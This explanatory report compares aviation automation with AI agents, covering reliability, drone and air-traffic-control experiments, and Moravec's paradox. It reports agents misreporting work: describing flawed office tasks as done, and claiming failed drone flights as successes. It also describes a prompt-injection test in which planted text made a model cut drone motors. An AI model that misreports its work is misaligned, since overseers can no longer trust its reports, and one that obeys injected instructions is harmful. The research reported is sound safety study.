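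Differences between tasks would explain all of these results. An agent that always succeeds at 80% of the kinds of task it meets and always fails at the other 20% would score 80% on both two-minute and two-hour tasks. Real agents seem to lie between this case and Ord's. They fail more often on longer tasks, but they also fail some short tasks every time and complete some long ones easily. An agent's horizon on one type of task is also a poor guide to its performance on other types. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in software, yet its successor, Opus 4.7, finished only 18.2% of computer tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours, even in its best setting.

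METR has begun to test models on work that is harder to check. It asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long time horizon on software tasks does not show that models can do a week of work in any office job.

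### What aviation means by reliable

An agent that succeeds half the time is useful to a programmer who can test the result, but aviation requires far greater reliability. The FAA's target is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). Engineers working on automatic landing in Britain aimed for a risk of about one in ten million, which was far too low to demonstrate with trial landings.

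The Trident had three autopilot channels working at the same time. If one disagreed with the other two, they outvoted it and a mechanism disconnected it. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a landing. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two channels fail is about

3 × (1 ÷ 10,000)² = 3 in 100 million

which meets the target. Now suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that strikes every channel at once, such as a design fault. The chance of losing the whole system rises to about one in a million, ten times worse than the target. Adding a fourth or fifth identical channel would hardly change that figure. The iced-up speed probes on Air France flight 447 failed in this way.

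Voting can help office agents too, if their failures are independent. If three agents are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But three runs of the same agent are rarely independent. For four of the models that Artificial Analysis tested, between 29% and 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt, so a vote among those attempts would not have corrected them.

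Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, had 28 models make 116,760 attempts at tasks from business software. When models from different laboratories failed the same task, they made an identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%, according to Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*. The company has a commercial interest in finding gaps and its tasks are private, but the result is plausible because these models learn from much of the same text. In their review of the field, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents that share a model, because such agents tend to fail together.

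Failures that recur on the same jobs are easier to manage because people can learn where to expect them. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of attempts. The first fails at random, so it has only a 43% chance of doing the same job correctly eight times in a row, and its work needs checking every time. The second always fails on the same tenth of jobs and never on the rest, so a manager can give that tenth to a person and trust the agent with everything else.

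Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference as *outcome consistency*. If p is an agent's success rate over repeated attempts at one task, its consistency is (2p − 1)². This is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so it is useful only alongside a success rate. They also test whether an agent copes with faults and changes in wording, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription", and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Across 15 models released over two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy did.

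A flaw is less harmful if the machine warns of it. When flight 447's speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, which left the crew with a hard problem but didn't hide that something was wrong. Office agents often give no warning. Artificial Analysis found 400 attempts in which the agent finished but lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Artificial Analysis had told the agents to stop only once they believed the work was complete.

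That makes the report almost useless as a check. If one attempt in five contains a flaw, and the agent reports 87% of the flawed attempts and all the sound ones as done, then 18% of its reports of success are false. A report of success therefore lowers a manager's estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 18%. Newer models may report more accurately. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate what it was able to do, though that is a narrower question than whether it has finished a job properly.

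Completion scores also don't count harm done along the way. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, one agent published a project's code as the user had asked, but included a file containing a secret key. Another saw that the computer had 398 MB of free space and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average because including it would make an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous 1% of the time look excellent.

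A reliability figure applies only to the system that produced it. An airline's automatic landing system keeps its approved design until its maker proves a change safe. Pan and colleagues argue for the same discipline with AI, retesting the affected parts whenever the model, prompt or tools change. Epoch AI published results for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in October 2026, and by its next round in November it was testing their successors.

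## The parts of a pilot's job that people still do, and language models in the cockpit

Epoch AI judged its agents on whole jobs, by the standard it sets for its own staff, but nobody judges an autopilot on a pilot's whole job. If a passenger has a heart attack over the Atlantic, the autopilot keeps flying towards New York until a person chooses another destination.

The claim that flying was easier to automate than office work has a weakness, because it compares the part of a pilot's job that engineers could describe in equations with everything an office worker does. A fairer comparison is with payroll arithmetic, which is also a closed task rather than an open-ended one. Computers took it over in the 1950s, more than ten years before automatic landing helped airline passengers in fog. Offices may even be ahead on open-ended tasks, since AI agents now finish some of them alone while every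 airliner still carries at least two pilots.

This objection does not refute the narrower claim that holding an aircraft on a path was easier to automate than open-ended computer work. But that claim compares two kinds of task that occur in both jobs. The tasks pilots still do should therefore resemble office work, and they mostly do.

### What the crew still does

| Task | What makes it open-ended | Similar office work |
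|---|---|---|
| Talking to controllers | Instructions come by voice, can change the plan, and may need a question or a refusal | Acting on messages that arrive during a job |
| Taxiing | The route also comes by voice, and vehicles or closed taxiways can block it | Using a website whose layout has just changed |
| Choosing a diversion | Weather, fuel, runways, hospitals and stranded passengers all count | Choosing a supplier when price, delivery and past promises conflict |
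| Handling combined failures | No checklist covers the combination | Settling an exception that no company rule covers |

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, describe what a pilot has to do in a medical emergency. The pilot has to judge how ill the passenger is, perhaps with advice from a doctor aboard or experts the airline can call, and the passenger's condition may keep changing. The pilot then has to decide whether to land early, and where. Two good captains might choose different airports for sensible reasons, so an autopilot would have no set target and therefore no error to reduce.

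Several failures at once are harder still. On 4 November 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart soon after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged several other systems. The crew received dozens of warnings, many with their own procedures, and spent about 50 minutes working through them. They chose not to move fuel between tanks because they did not trust the damaged fuel system. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, and all 469 people aboard survived.

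Ella Atkins, who heads aerospace engineering at Virginia Tech, told Aerospace America that flying is easier to automate than driving, except in emergencies. A car in trouble can stop, but an aircraft still has to land safely. Atkins also said software could replace the flight engineer in the 1980s because the job was "all math", done on temperatures, pressures and fuel quantities.

Talking to controllers and taxiing may be different, because part of the difficulty comes from how airports and airlines have arranged the work. According to Atkins, pilots often have to take over because the industry kept voice radio, which bypasses the aircraft's computers. Controllers and cockpits can already exchange some instructions as digital messages, and Rutten and colleagues suggest that flights with only one pilot at the controls might have to use them. Taxiing has also been automated in tests. FLYER,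 a British aviation magazine, shows an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while two pilots held their hands just off the controls.

### One pilot instead of two

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in all jets, and in other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps, so that airlines could carry fewer pilots. The autopilot would have to be on, with no serious failure and no foreseeable trouble with weather or airspace. The second pilot could therefore sleep only while the flight stayed a closed task, and any event that called for a difficult decision would end the period with one pilot flying.

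Rutten and colleagues, working for EASA at Dutch and German aerospace research centres, drew on Airbus simulator tests of having one pilot fly alone while the other sleeps. Crews dealt with an engine fire as well under this arrangement as under the usual one, and the pilots flying alone found the workload comfortable. But those pilots were bored, and after a sudden wake-up the crews found it hard to work as a team again. The sleeping pilot would be out of touch for 120 to 150 minutes, whereas the naps that pilots may already take in their seats last 45 minutes at most, and grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. One pilot who was handling a medical emergency alone made an error in choosing a diversion airport, which was discovered only after the second pilot returned.

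In June 2025 EASA concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what the agency wants before it reconsiders, including systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and act as a safety backup. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) quotes EASA as calling single-pilot flights "not foreseeable in the next decade".

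These findings leave the safety of a lone pilot unproven, but they don't show that flying with one is dangerous. The researchers could not judge the systems meant to help that pilot because the manufacturers had not given them details. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further and doubts that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. The pilots it represents have jobs at stake, but the error over the diversion airport supports its point about cross-checking.

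American rules have also moved towards requiring more pilots. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets certified for two. The change affected about 1,250 aircraft. The FAA's reasons included fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions, according to *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026). Since many operators had broken the conditions, we can infer little from the decision about what a lone pilot with better automation could do.

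### Emergency landings and a machine that uses the radio

Garmin's emergency system, which landed a turboprop in Colorado in December 2025, chooses a diversion airport. That choice is simpler in an emergency because any safe landing counts as a success and controllers move other traffic out of the way. The program doesn't have to consider whether 300 passengers can find hotels, and it can rank airports by measurable things such as runway length, weather and fuel.

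The Colorado landing was also a milder test than it first appeared. The Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet and the system switched itself on. FLYING's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the two pilots aboard were conscious and chose to leave it on and watch it because conditions were complex. The system flew the aircraft well, but AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that its automated messages wrongly indicated that the pilots were incapacitated.

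By mid-October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft carried the system, and this was still its only recorded emergency use (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). We can learn almost nothing from one success about how often the system would fail. In September, the FAA and EASA approved an emergency landing system of this type for another aircraft, the Pilatus PC-12 Pro (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

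Merlin Labs, an American start-up, is trying to automate more of the pilot's ordinary work. In *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, Muntean describes a 2026 flight in the company's Cessna Caravan. The system interpreted spoken instructions from a mock air traffic controller and answered by radio in a computerised voice. When the test pilot said "Authorize", the aircraft turned to its new course. The system later flew the approach to touchdown in a slight crosswind. Merlin has made hundreds of test flights, is seeking FAA certification and has an Air Force contract worth more than $100 million to bring the system to C-130 transports. Its chief executive, Matthew George, says the aim is to put AI alongside human pilots and that pilotless passenger flights are still far away.

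### Why people get the hardest moments

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the work left to people tends to be difficult. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires a clear picture of the situation, which someone who has only been watching may lack, and skills that fade without practice. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual after less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

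Air France flight 447 fits this argument closely, because the autopilot handed control to the pilots only after the airspeed readings had failed. Switching the automation back on doesn't always help, either. Ask the Pilot's *Two Pilots, One Pilot, No Pilots* (2023), written by an airline pilot, points out that many of the busiest moments have little to do with automation, and that both pilots can be fully occupied whether it is on or off. Airline accident rates have fallen greatly since the 1980s, so none of this implies that automation has made flying more dangerous overall.

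Bainbridge's argument also complicates comparisons between pilots and office workers, because engineers have already automated many of the easy parts of flying, and the tasks pilots still do are therefore a biased sample. The same may happen in offices. If an agent pays the routine invoices, a manager will see only the unusual ones, and after a year may have forgotten what a normal invoice looks like.

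### A language model at the controls

If the remaining work in the cockpit resembles office work, language models might be able to do some of it. It is less clear that they could keep an aircraft steady, as Sperry's gyroscopes did. In an experiment in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote its own controller for a simulated Cessna. The aircraft took off and cruised, then crashed after about 20 seconds without active control. One crash is not enough to estimate a success rate, but it illustrates the difference between writing a rule that corrects an aircraft continuously and making each correction oneself.

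Delay alone makes a language model a poor substitute for an autopilot. In drone tests, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, found that models typically took between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, to read the latest result and issue the next command. An autopilot that corrects 200 times a second makes between 120 and 620 corrections in that time, and long gaps between corrections can make an aircraft overshoot its target by more each time.

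Language models are also worse than specialised programs at predicting an aircraft's motion. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 41 models recorded data from light aircraft and asked for the next position and attitude. It also compared a few models more closely with specialised forecasting programs. All of these did reasonably well in cruise and descent, with average errors of 7 to 10 on a scale that mixes several units. In climb and approach, the language models' errors rose above 13, while the best specialised program stayed below 8. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, were already old. The test also included no feedback, which would let a controller correct a poor prediction a moment later.

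### Language models directing drones

In Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, a language model could call tools such as "take off" or "fly to this point", and an ordinary free autopilot, either ArduPilot or PX4, carried out the commands. In simulation, eight of eleven models had completion rates of at least 90% across six routine missions on ArduPilot, and seven did on PX4. These rates are somewhat generous because the researchers repeated some failed flights after fixing faults in their own software. Real drones succeeded in 25 of 27 scored flights, which took place inside netted cages with a safety pilot ready to cut the motors.

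In one mission, the models had to climb to 20 m, hold for about ten seconds and land. The holds lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 26 of 110 were within two seconds of the target. A language model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another tool call, so its hold lasts as long as its calls take. The scores above ignore the length of the hold. If they had counted it, only one model would have reached 90% on ArduPilot and only three on PX4.

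The models also reported failures as successes, as office agents often do. They told the operator that 62 of 124 failed flights had succeeded. Some of these errors arose because the software between the model and the drone returned "success" when the autopilot had accepted a command but the drone had not yet moved. But in 34 cases, nothing in the software's messages supported the claim. In one flight, the drone should have returned to its launch point, but the model declared the mission complete while giving a position 1,209 m away.

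A fixed script with no language model passed all eight missions it attempted on ArduPilot, faster than the language models and with exact timing. The models were more useful when the task was not fixed in advance. When asked to fly to the nearest hospital, which they had to find with a map service, they succeeded in 37 of 51 trials.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, let models do more of the flying. After each camera image, the model chose a point to fly towards, turned the drone, paused to think or declared that it had arrived. A conventional controller then carried out the move. In a second test, each model managed four drones, either choosing every move itself or giving written orders to four copies of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 2, each flying one drone. The table shows success rates in simulation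 for the four leading models.

| Model | Delay per decision | Still target | Moving target | Flying four drones | Commanding four drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 s | 87.5% | 55% | 50% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 s | 57.5% | 40% | 47% | 87% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 2.0 s | 62.5% | 70% | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 s | 55% | 62.5% | 13% | 60% |

The two slower models did much worse when the target moved, and the two faster ones did slightly better. The time each model takes to decide may explain the gap. Outdoors, one move covers at most 3 m and takes up to 2.5 seconds, and the target moves at 0.3 m/s. If the drone waits 3.5 seconds for each decision, a target moving directly away covers 1.8 m per cycle, so the drone gains 1.2 m every six seconds. With a delay of 1.4 seconds, it gains about 1.8 m every 3.9 seconds, more than twice as fast.

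Delay mattered even more on real drones, where radio links added to it. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached still targets in nine of ten flights and moving targets in none of ten. A much smaller model that Park and colleagues had trained for the task had a delay of 0.6 seconds and reached moving targets in five of ten flights. But when it commanded four drones in simulation, it succeeded in only one of 30 episodes. In these tests, quick reactions and good judgement came from different models, so it made sense to split the two jobs between them.

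Judgement is still a weak point in drone inspection. *ActiveFly-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used questions, such as what was under a tree, that a drone could answer only by moving to a better viewpoint. People succeeded 97% of the time. The best automated system, in which a language model planned the view and a learned program flew the drone, succeeded 49% of the time. Success rose to 60% when a person took over the planning, and to 69% when a person took over the flying instead. Flying was the larger weakness, although the program had to work out from a written description how to move the drone and its camera, which is much harder than holding a height.

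### Language models as air traffic controllers

Talking to controllers is the cockpit task that seems best suited to a language model. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in the controller's role instead of the pilot's. They played the controller for a light aircraft touring San Francisco Bay, answering 36 transmissions that a real pilot had made. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 5. They averaged about 4.1 for brevity and for using the aircraft's callsign properly, but only 2.1 for giving correct instructions. A human expert who rescored a sample gave scores about a point higher but also ranked correctness lowest. A reply that sounds professional but contains the wrong instruction is dangerous, because a pilot may trust it for its fluency.

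Errors also accumulated over a conversation. With the longest and strictest set of instructions, the models began answering "Roger" when the pilot needed a real instruction, and each "Roger" made the next more likely. When Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controller's, most of the damage disappeared.

The models failed partly because they had only the text of the conversation, while a controller also sees aircraft on radar and knows the weather and the traffic at neighbouring airports. A model with live radar data might therefore score higher. But the pilot's side was recorded, so the pilot could not question a bad instruction, and the test left out some of the trouble that a wrong reply would cause. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend keeping current models out of the control loop and using them to draft routine messages, train controllers and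 screen recordings.

### The model chooses and the autopilot flies

The more successful of these systems divide the work much as a crew and an autopilot do. The language model interprets a request and picks the next goal every few seconds, while a conventional autopilot holds the aircraft steady and flies it to that goal. The language model acts as another control loop outside the autopilot's nested loops, and it runs more slowly than any of them.

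This arrangement protects the aircraft from the model's delay but not from its bad decisions. Ramos Silva and Burke therefore treat the model as an untrusted commander and have ordinary software check every command. They asked models to fly to a point 50 km away, outside the permitted area. The model declined in 48 of 110 trials. In the other 62 it issued the command, and the software blocked it every time.

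A safeguard that depended on the model worked less well. The software required the model to send back a one-time code before the motors would be cut. Ramos Silva and Burke then planted an instruction to cut the motors in the text the model was reading. With reasoning switched off, one version of xAI's Grok 4.20 returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, though the simulated drone was on the ground each time. With reasoning on, it refused every time. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a confirmation that the model can neither read nor send, such as a button that a person presses. Merlin's test pilot gives a similar confirmation by saying "Authorize".

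EASA has been drafting similar guidance. According to Ramos Silva and Burke's summary, the draft allows a large general-purpose model only in functions where its failure could cause no more than a slight loss of safety. Under such a rule, a language model could probably list diversion airports for a crew, but a pilot would still have to choose one.

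## Moravec's paradox and other orderings of what is hard for machines

A language model can interpret a spoken request but reacts too slowly to hold an aircraft level, which Sperry's gyroscopes could do without processing any language. Robotics researchers saw a similar mismatch in the 1970s, when computers that could prove theorems struggled to pick up toy blocks. People now call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, and many use it to explain which work machines take over first. Flight seems at first to contradict it, because keeping an aircraft level is a physical skill that was automated decades before office work.

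### The observation and its explanations

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was hard or even impossible to make them perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gives some of the evidence. The reasoning programs of the early 1970s did about as well as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. By 1991, chess computers at Moravec's university ranked among the world's top 100 players, but somebody had to type in the moves, and a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

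Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, had reached the same view by building a block-stacking robot with a mechanical hand and a television camera. *Easy Things Are Hard* (Minsky, 1986) describes the hundreds of small programs the robot needed, including some that checked at every step whether the planned movement had really happened. Even keeping the robot from reusing a block already in the tower was a problem. Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, blamed researchers for equating intelligence with whatever highly educated men found challenging, such as chess and algebra, and ignoring what any four-year-old can do, such as telling a cup from a chair.

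Moravec's paradox is well supported as a description of what computers could and could not do by the 1980s. Moravec's evolutionary explanation was that animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so their brains do both extremely well, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people are not very good at it. Minsky noted that "we're least aware of what our minds do best", which suggests another reason, since programmers cannot write down a skill they don't notice themselves using.

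Moravec's own figures are also evidence that machines lacked computing power. He estimated that matching the edge and motion detection in one human retina would take a billion operations a second, as much as a leading supercomputer of the time could do. If computing power was the main obstacle, perception should have improved as chips did, however long ago the skill evolved. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that this is roughly what happened. Object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, when researchers began running neural networks on graphics chips, although most of the ideas dated from the 1980s.

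### Where flight fits

Sperry's stabiliser kept an aircraft level in 1914, 42 years before the Logic Theorist, an early reasoning program, proved theorems in logic. Moravec's ordering would have put flying late, because flying is a form of movement.

The evolutionary age of a skill doesn't explain why flight was easy to automate. Evolution has been refining flight in birds for more than 100 million years, and Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, used birds as an example of how a mobile way of life encourages intelligence. If older skills were harder to reproduce, flight should be hard too. A defender of the paradox can reply that it compares machines with people, who never evolved to fly and so have only a shallow skill for a machine to match. People do fly badly without help. The balance organs in the inner ear stop registering a steady turn after several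 seconds, so a pilot in cloud without instruments can bank into a spiral while feeling level. But this explains only why flying seems difficult to people, not why a few gyroscopes were enough to automate it.

A better explanation is that empty air and good instruments remove most of the need for perception. Someone walking across a room has to find the floor, the furniture and the door, while an autopilot holding altitude needs a few numbers that instruments supply. A three-term controller takes roughly ten additions and multiplications per update. Ten such controllers running 50 times a second need about 5,000 operations a second, and Moravec's estimate for a single retina is 200,000 times that.

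Landing comes close to a controlled comparison, because the task stayed the same while the perception it required changed. In 1937 an aircraft landed itself by following radio beams, which meant it didn't have to find the runway by sight, and airliners did so routinely by the 1970s. Airbus didn't complete its trials with cameras and image recognition until 2020. Airlines had little reason to pay for cameras while the beams worked, so the gap exaggerates the difference in difficulty. But other flying tasks that rely on perception have also been hard to automate. Taxiing, which student pilots learn early, remains mostly manual on airliners. Drones that had to find a good viewpoint to answer a question succeeded about half as often as people.

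Flight was automated early because engineers could leave out the part of movement that Moravec was writing about. Moravec suggested a similar shortcut for household robots, which could find their position from a few small transmitters placed around them.

### Rules, tacit skill and checking

Economists have sorted tasks differently. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) call a task *routine* if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Both mental and physical tasks can be routine, such as bookkeeping and watching the temperature of a steel finishing line. They found that from the 1970s American work shifted away from routine tasks, mostly in the industries that were adopting computers fastest. The shift was small in the 1960s, before most of those industries had computers. An autopilot's work is routine in this sense because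 its designers could write out the rule it follows.

Autor and colleagues explained why other tasks were hard to program by citing the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Such *tacit knowledge* includes how to drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, two of their examples of nonroutine work.

Tacit knowledge and missing rules don't always go together, though. A pilot who raises the nose by feel just before touchdown may be unable to explain the timing, but engineers didn't need that knowledge because an autopilot can land the aircraft using the formula height ÷ 5 + 2. Conversely, a promise a manager made to a supplier over lunch isn't tacit, since the manager could state it in one sentence, but an agent can't act on it until someone does.

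Machine learning has separated the two ideas further. A neural network can learn a tacit skill from examples, so nobody has to state the rule. Banks were already using such networks to read some handwritten cheques in the late 1990s. Autor and colleagues mentioned pattern-recognition software in a footnote but judged that it had played little part in computerisation by then. Epoch AI notes that later progress overturned a 2013 prediction by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne that automation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency.

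Wei's rule gives another ordering, based on how easy tasks are to check. In the table below, each "yes" is a reason to expect machines to master a task late.

| Task | Relies on old human skills | Hard for people to explain | Nobody can write the rules | Hard to check | When machines managed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding an aircraft level | No | Partly | No | No | 1914 |
| Driving in city traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | From about 2020, in some cities |
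| Proving a famous conjecture | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2026 |
| Settling an unusual expense claim | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not reliably by late 2026 |

The column on old skills depends on a judgement about what each task involves. Driving is as recent as flying, but it relies on ancient abilities such as tracking moving objects and guessing what others will do. Handling an expense claim involves reading, a recent skill, but also the much older skill of working out what a colleague meant. Someone who divides the tasks differently could reverse several of these answers.

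### Driving

Autor and colleagues were right in 2003 that computers could not drive through a city. But in November 2026 Fortune reported that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, was giving more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Driving, a task with a "yes" in three of the four columns, was thus being done without a human at the controls, while airliners still carry two pilots. The comparison slightly favors the cars, because a car in trouble can stop and an airliner in flight cannot.

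Freeways should be easier than city streets because they have no pedestrians or crossings. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its cars then had trouble with roadworks. SFist (2026) quoted a passenger in the San Francisco Bay Area who wrote in May 2026 that a car had driven through cones and swerved around trucks while police chased it. Waymo suspended its freeway service.

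In July Waymo gave two possible causes in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The software could fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. NHTSA said the problem affected up to 3,871 cars and that Waymo was still developing a remedy. It was the fleet's sixth recall, and earlier ones concerned flooded roads and stopped school buses.

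The cars later returned to freeways, but on 11 November California barred them again after several entered a closed construction area and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

A self-driving car that enters a closed road because it didn't recognise the closure has the kind of perceptual weakness that Moravec described. If it recognised the closure but drove in to avoid something else, its priorities were wrong, which is closer to an office agent mishandling an exception. The rule against entering a closed road is easy to write, but the car also has to determine when the rule applies and what should outweigh it.

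The good safety record is compatible with the suspension because closures are so rare that mishandling them would hardly change an average over 270 million miles, only part of which can have been on freeways. Autor and colleagues cite Herbert Simon, who observed in 1960 that "environmental control is a substitute for flexibility". Waymo prepares by mapping its roads in detail, and those maps are most likely to be out of date at roadworks. Road crews, unlike airports, don't always publish closures in a form that a machine's operators can rely on.

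### A proof of 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof produced with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, and a 76,000-line version followed within the week.

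This result is evidence against an ordering based on written rules. Nobody could have written instructions for finding the proof, and mathematicians often can't explain why one approach looks more promising than another. The result fits the evolutionary ordering, because advanced mathematics is a very recent skill, and it fits an ordering by ease of checking equally well. People had to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, which is a tiny part of the work, and the computer could check the rest.

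But the history of mathematics by machine fits the paradox less well. In 1956 the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on logic. Computers learned to recognise objects in photographs during the seventy years between the Logic Theorist and the Riemann proof. Machines therefore managed some kinds of reasoning before perception and others after it.

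Separating evolutionary age from ease of checking requires other examples. Philosophical argument is recent and hard to check, and in METR's tests language models were worse than people at judging it. Drone racing relies on the ancient skills of seeing and moving but is easy to score, and autonomous drones have beaten human champions at it. Both cases favour ease of checking as the explanation. But two convenient examples can't settle the matter, and the main criticism of Moravec's paradox is that it rests on such examples.

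### Selected examples

In January 2026 Narayanan argued that nobody had tested the paradox systematically. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and check whether the two are related. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them and ignore those that are easy for both people and AI, such as playing noughts and crosses or measuring the brightness of an image, and those that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting hit songs.

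Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Difficulty for people then does not predict difficulty for AI. Suppose also that researchers overlook 90 of the tasks that are easy for both and 90 that are hard for both.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 10 | 100 |
| Hard for people | 100 | 10 |

Among the remaining tasks, 91% of those that are easy for people are hard for AI, so Moravec's paradox looks like a law of nature.

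Jobs may go through a similar selection. Once a machine can do a simple task cheaply, employers stop paying people for it, and tasks that nobody can do rarely become jobs. The paradox could therefore describe the remaining paid work fairly well without explaining why any particular task is hard for machines.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because abstract reasoning may be impossible to learn without the older skills. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in narrow settings with complete rules. Claude's part in the Riemann proof weakens this objection for mathematics, since a language model has never walked or caught a ball, though it did learn from text by people who had. The proof also counts against Narayanan's broader view that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. It fits much better with Narayanan's suggestion that AI reasoning may be limited by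 a lack of *verifiers*, quick and accurate ways to tell good answers from bad ones. Lean is a verifier for proofs, but courts provide nothing comparable for legal arguments.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) defends the paradox as one signal among several and gives a more careful version of the evolutionary argument. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify the strength of each connection. Evolution must have shaped the brain's structure and its way of learning, and each person learns the rest. By Erdil's estimate, a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations before the age of 30. Leading AI systems use more operations than that in training and are trained on far more data, so on tasks where people still do better, their brains must learn more efficiently.

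Evolution would have improved learning most for skills that are both old and important for survival, such as seeing and moving. Communication is also old, but Erdil argues that being good at it gave little advantage when other members of the species were not, and computers now exchange information far faster than people can.

Erdil also argues that a large gap between average and excellent performers with the same training suggests that machines will take over a task early, because people differ little in skills that evolution has strongly optimized. The gap is large in mathematical research, and in December 2024 Erdil listed the abstract parts of this research among the work that AI would automate before plumbing or surgery.

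Erdil calls the test imperfect, and one weakness is that people also differ little at easy tasks. Almost every adult can draw at noughts and crosses, and trained pilots probably differ little in how well they hold an altitude, yet machines mastered both long ago. A small gap between people may therefore mean either that a skill is ancient and complex or that there is little to learn.

### Computer use as the modern paradox

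Yu Su, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, applied the idea to office software in *Computer Use* (2025). Su contrasts AI systems that had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with computer-use agents that completed 30% to 60% of mostly simple test tasks. Clicking through a website, which people do with hardly any thought, was harder for machines than olympiad problems.

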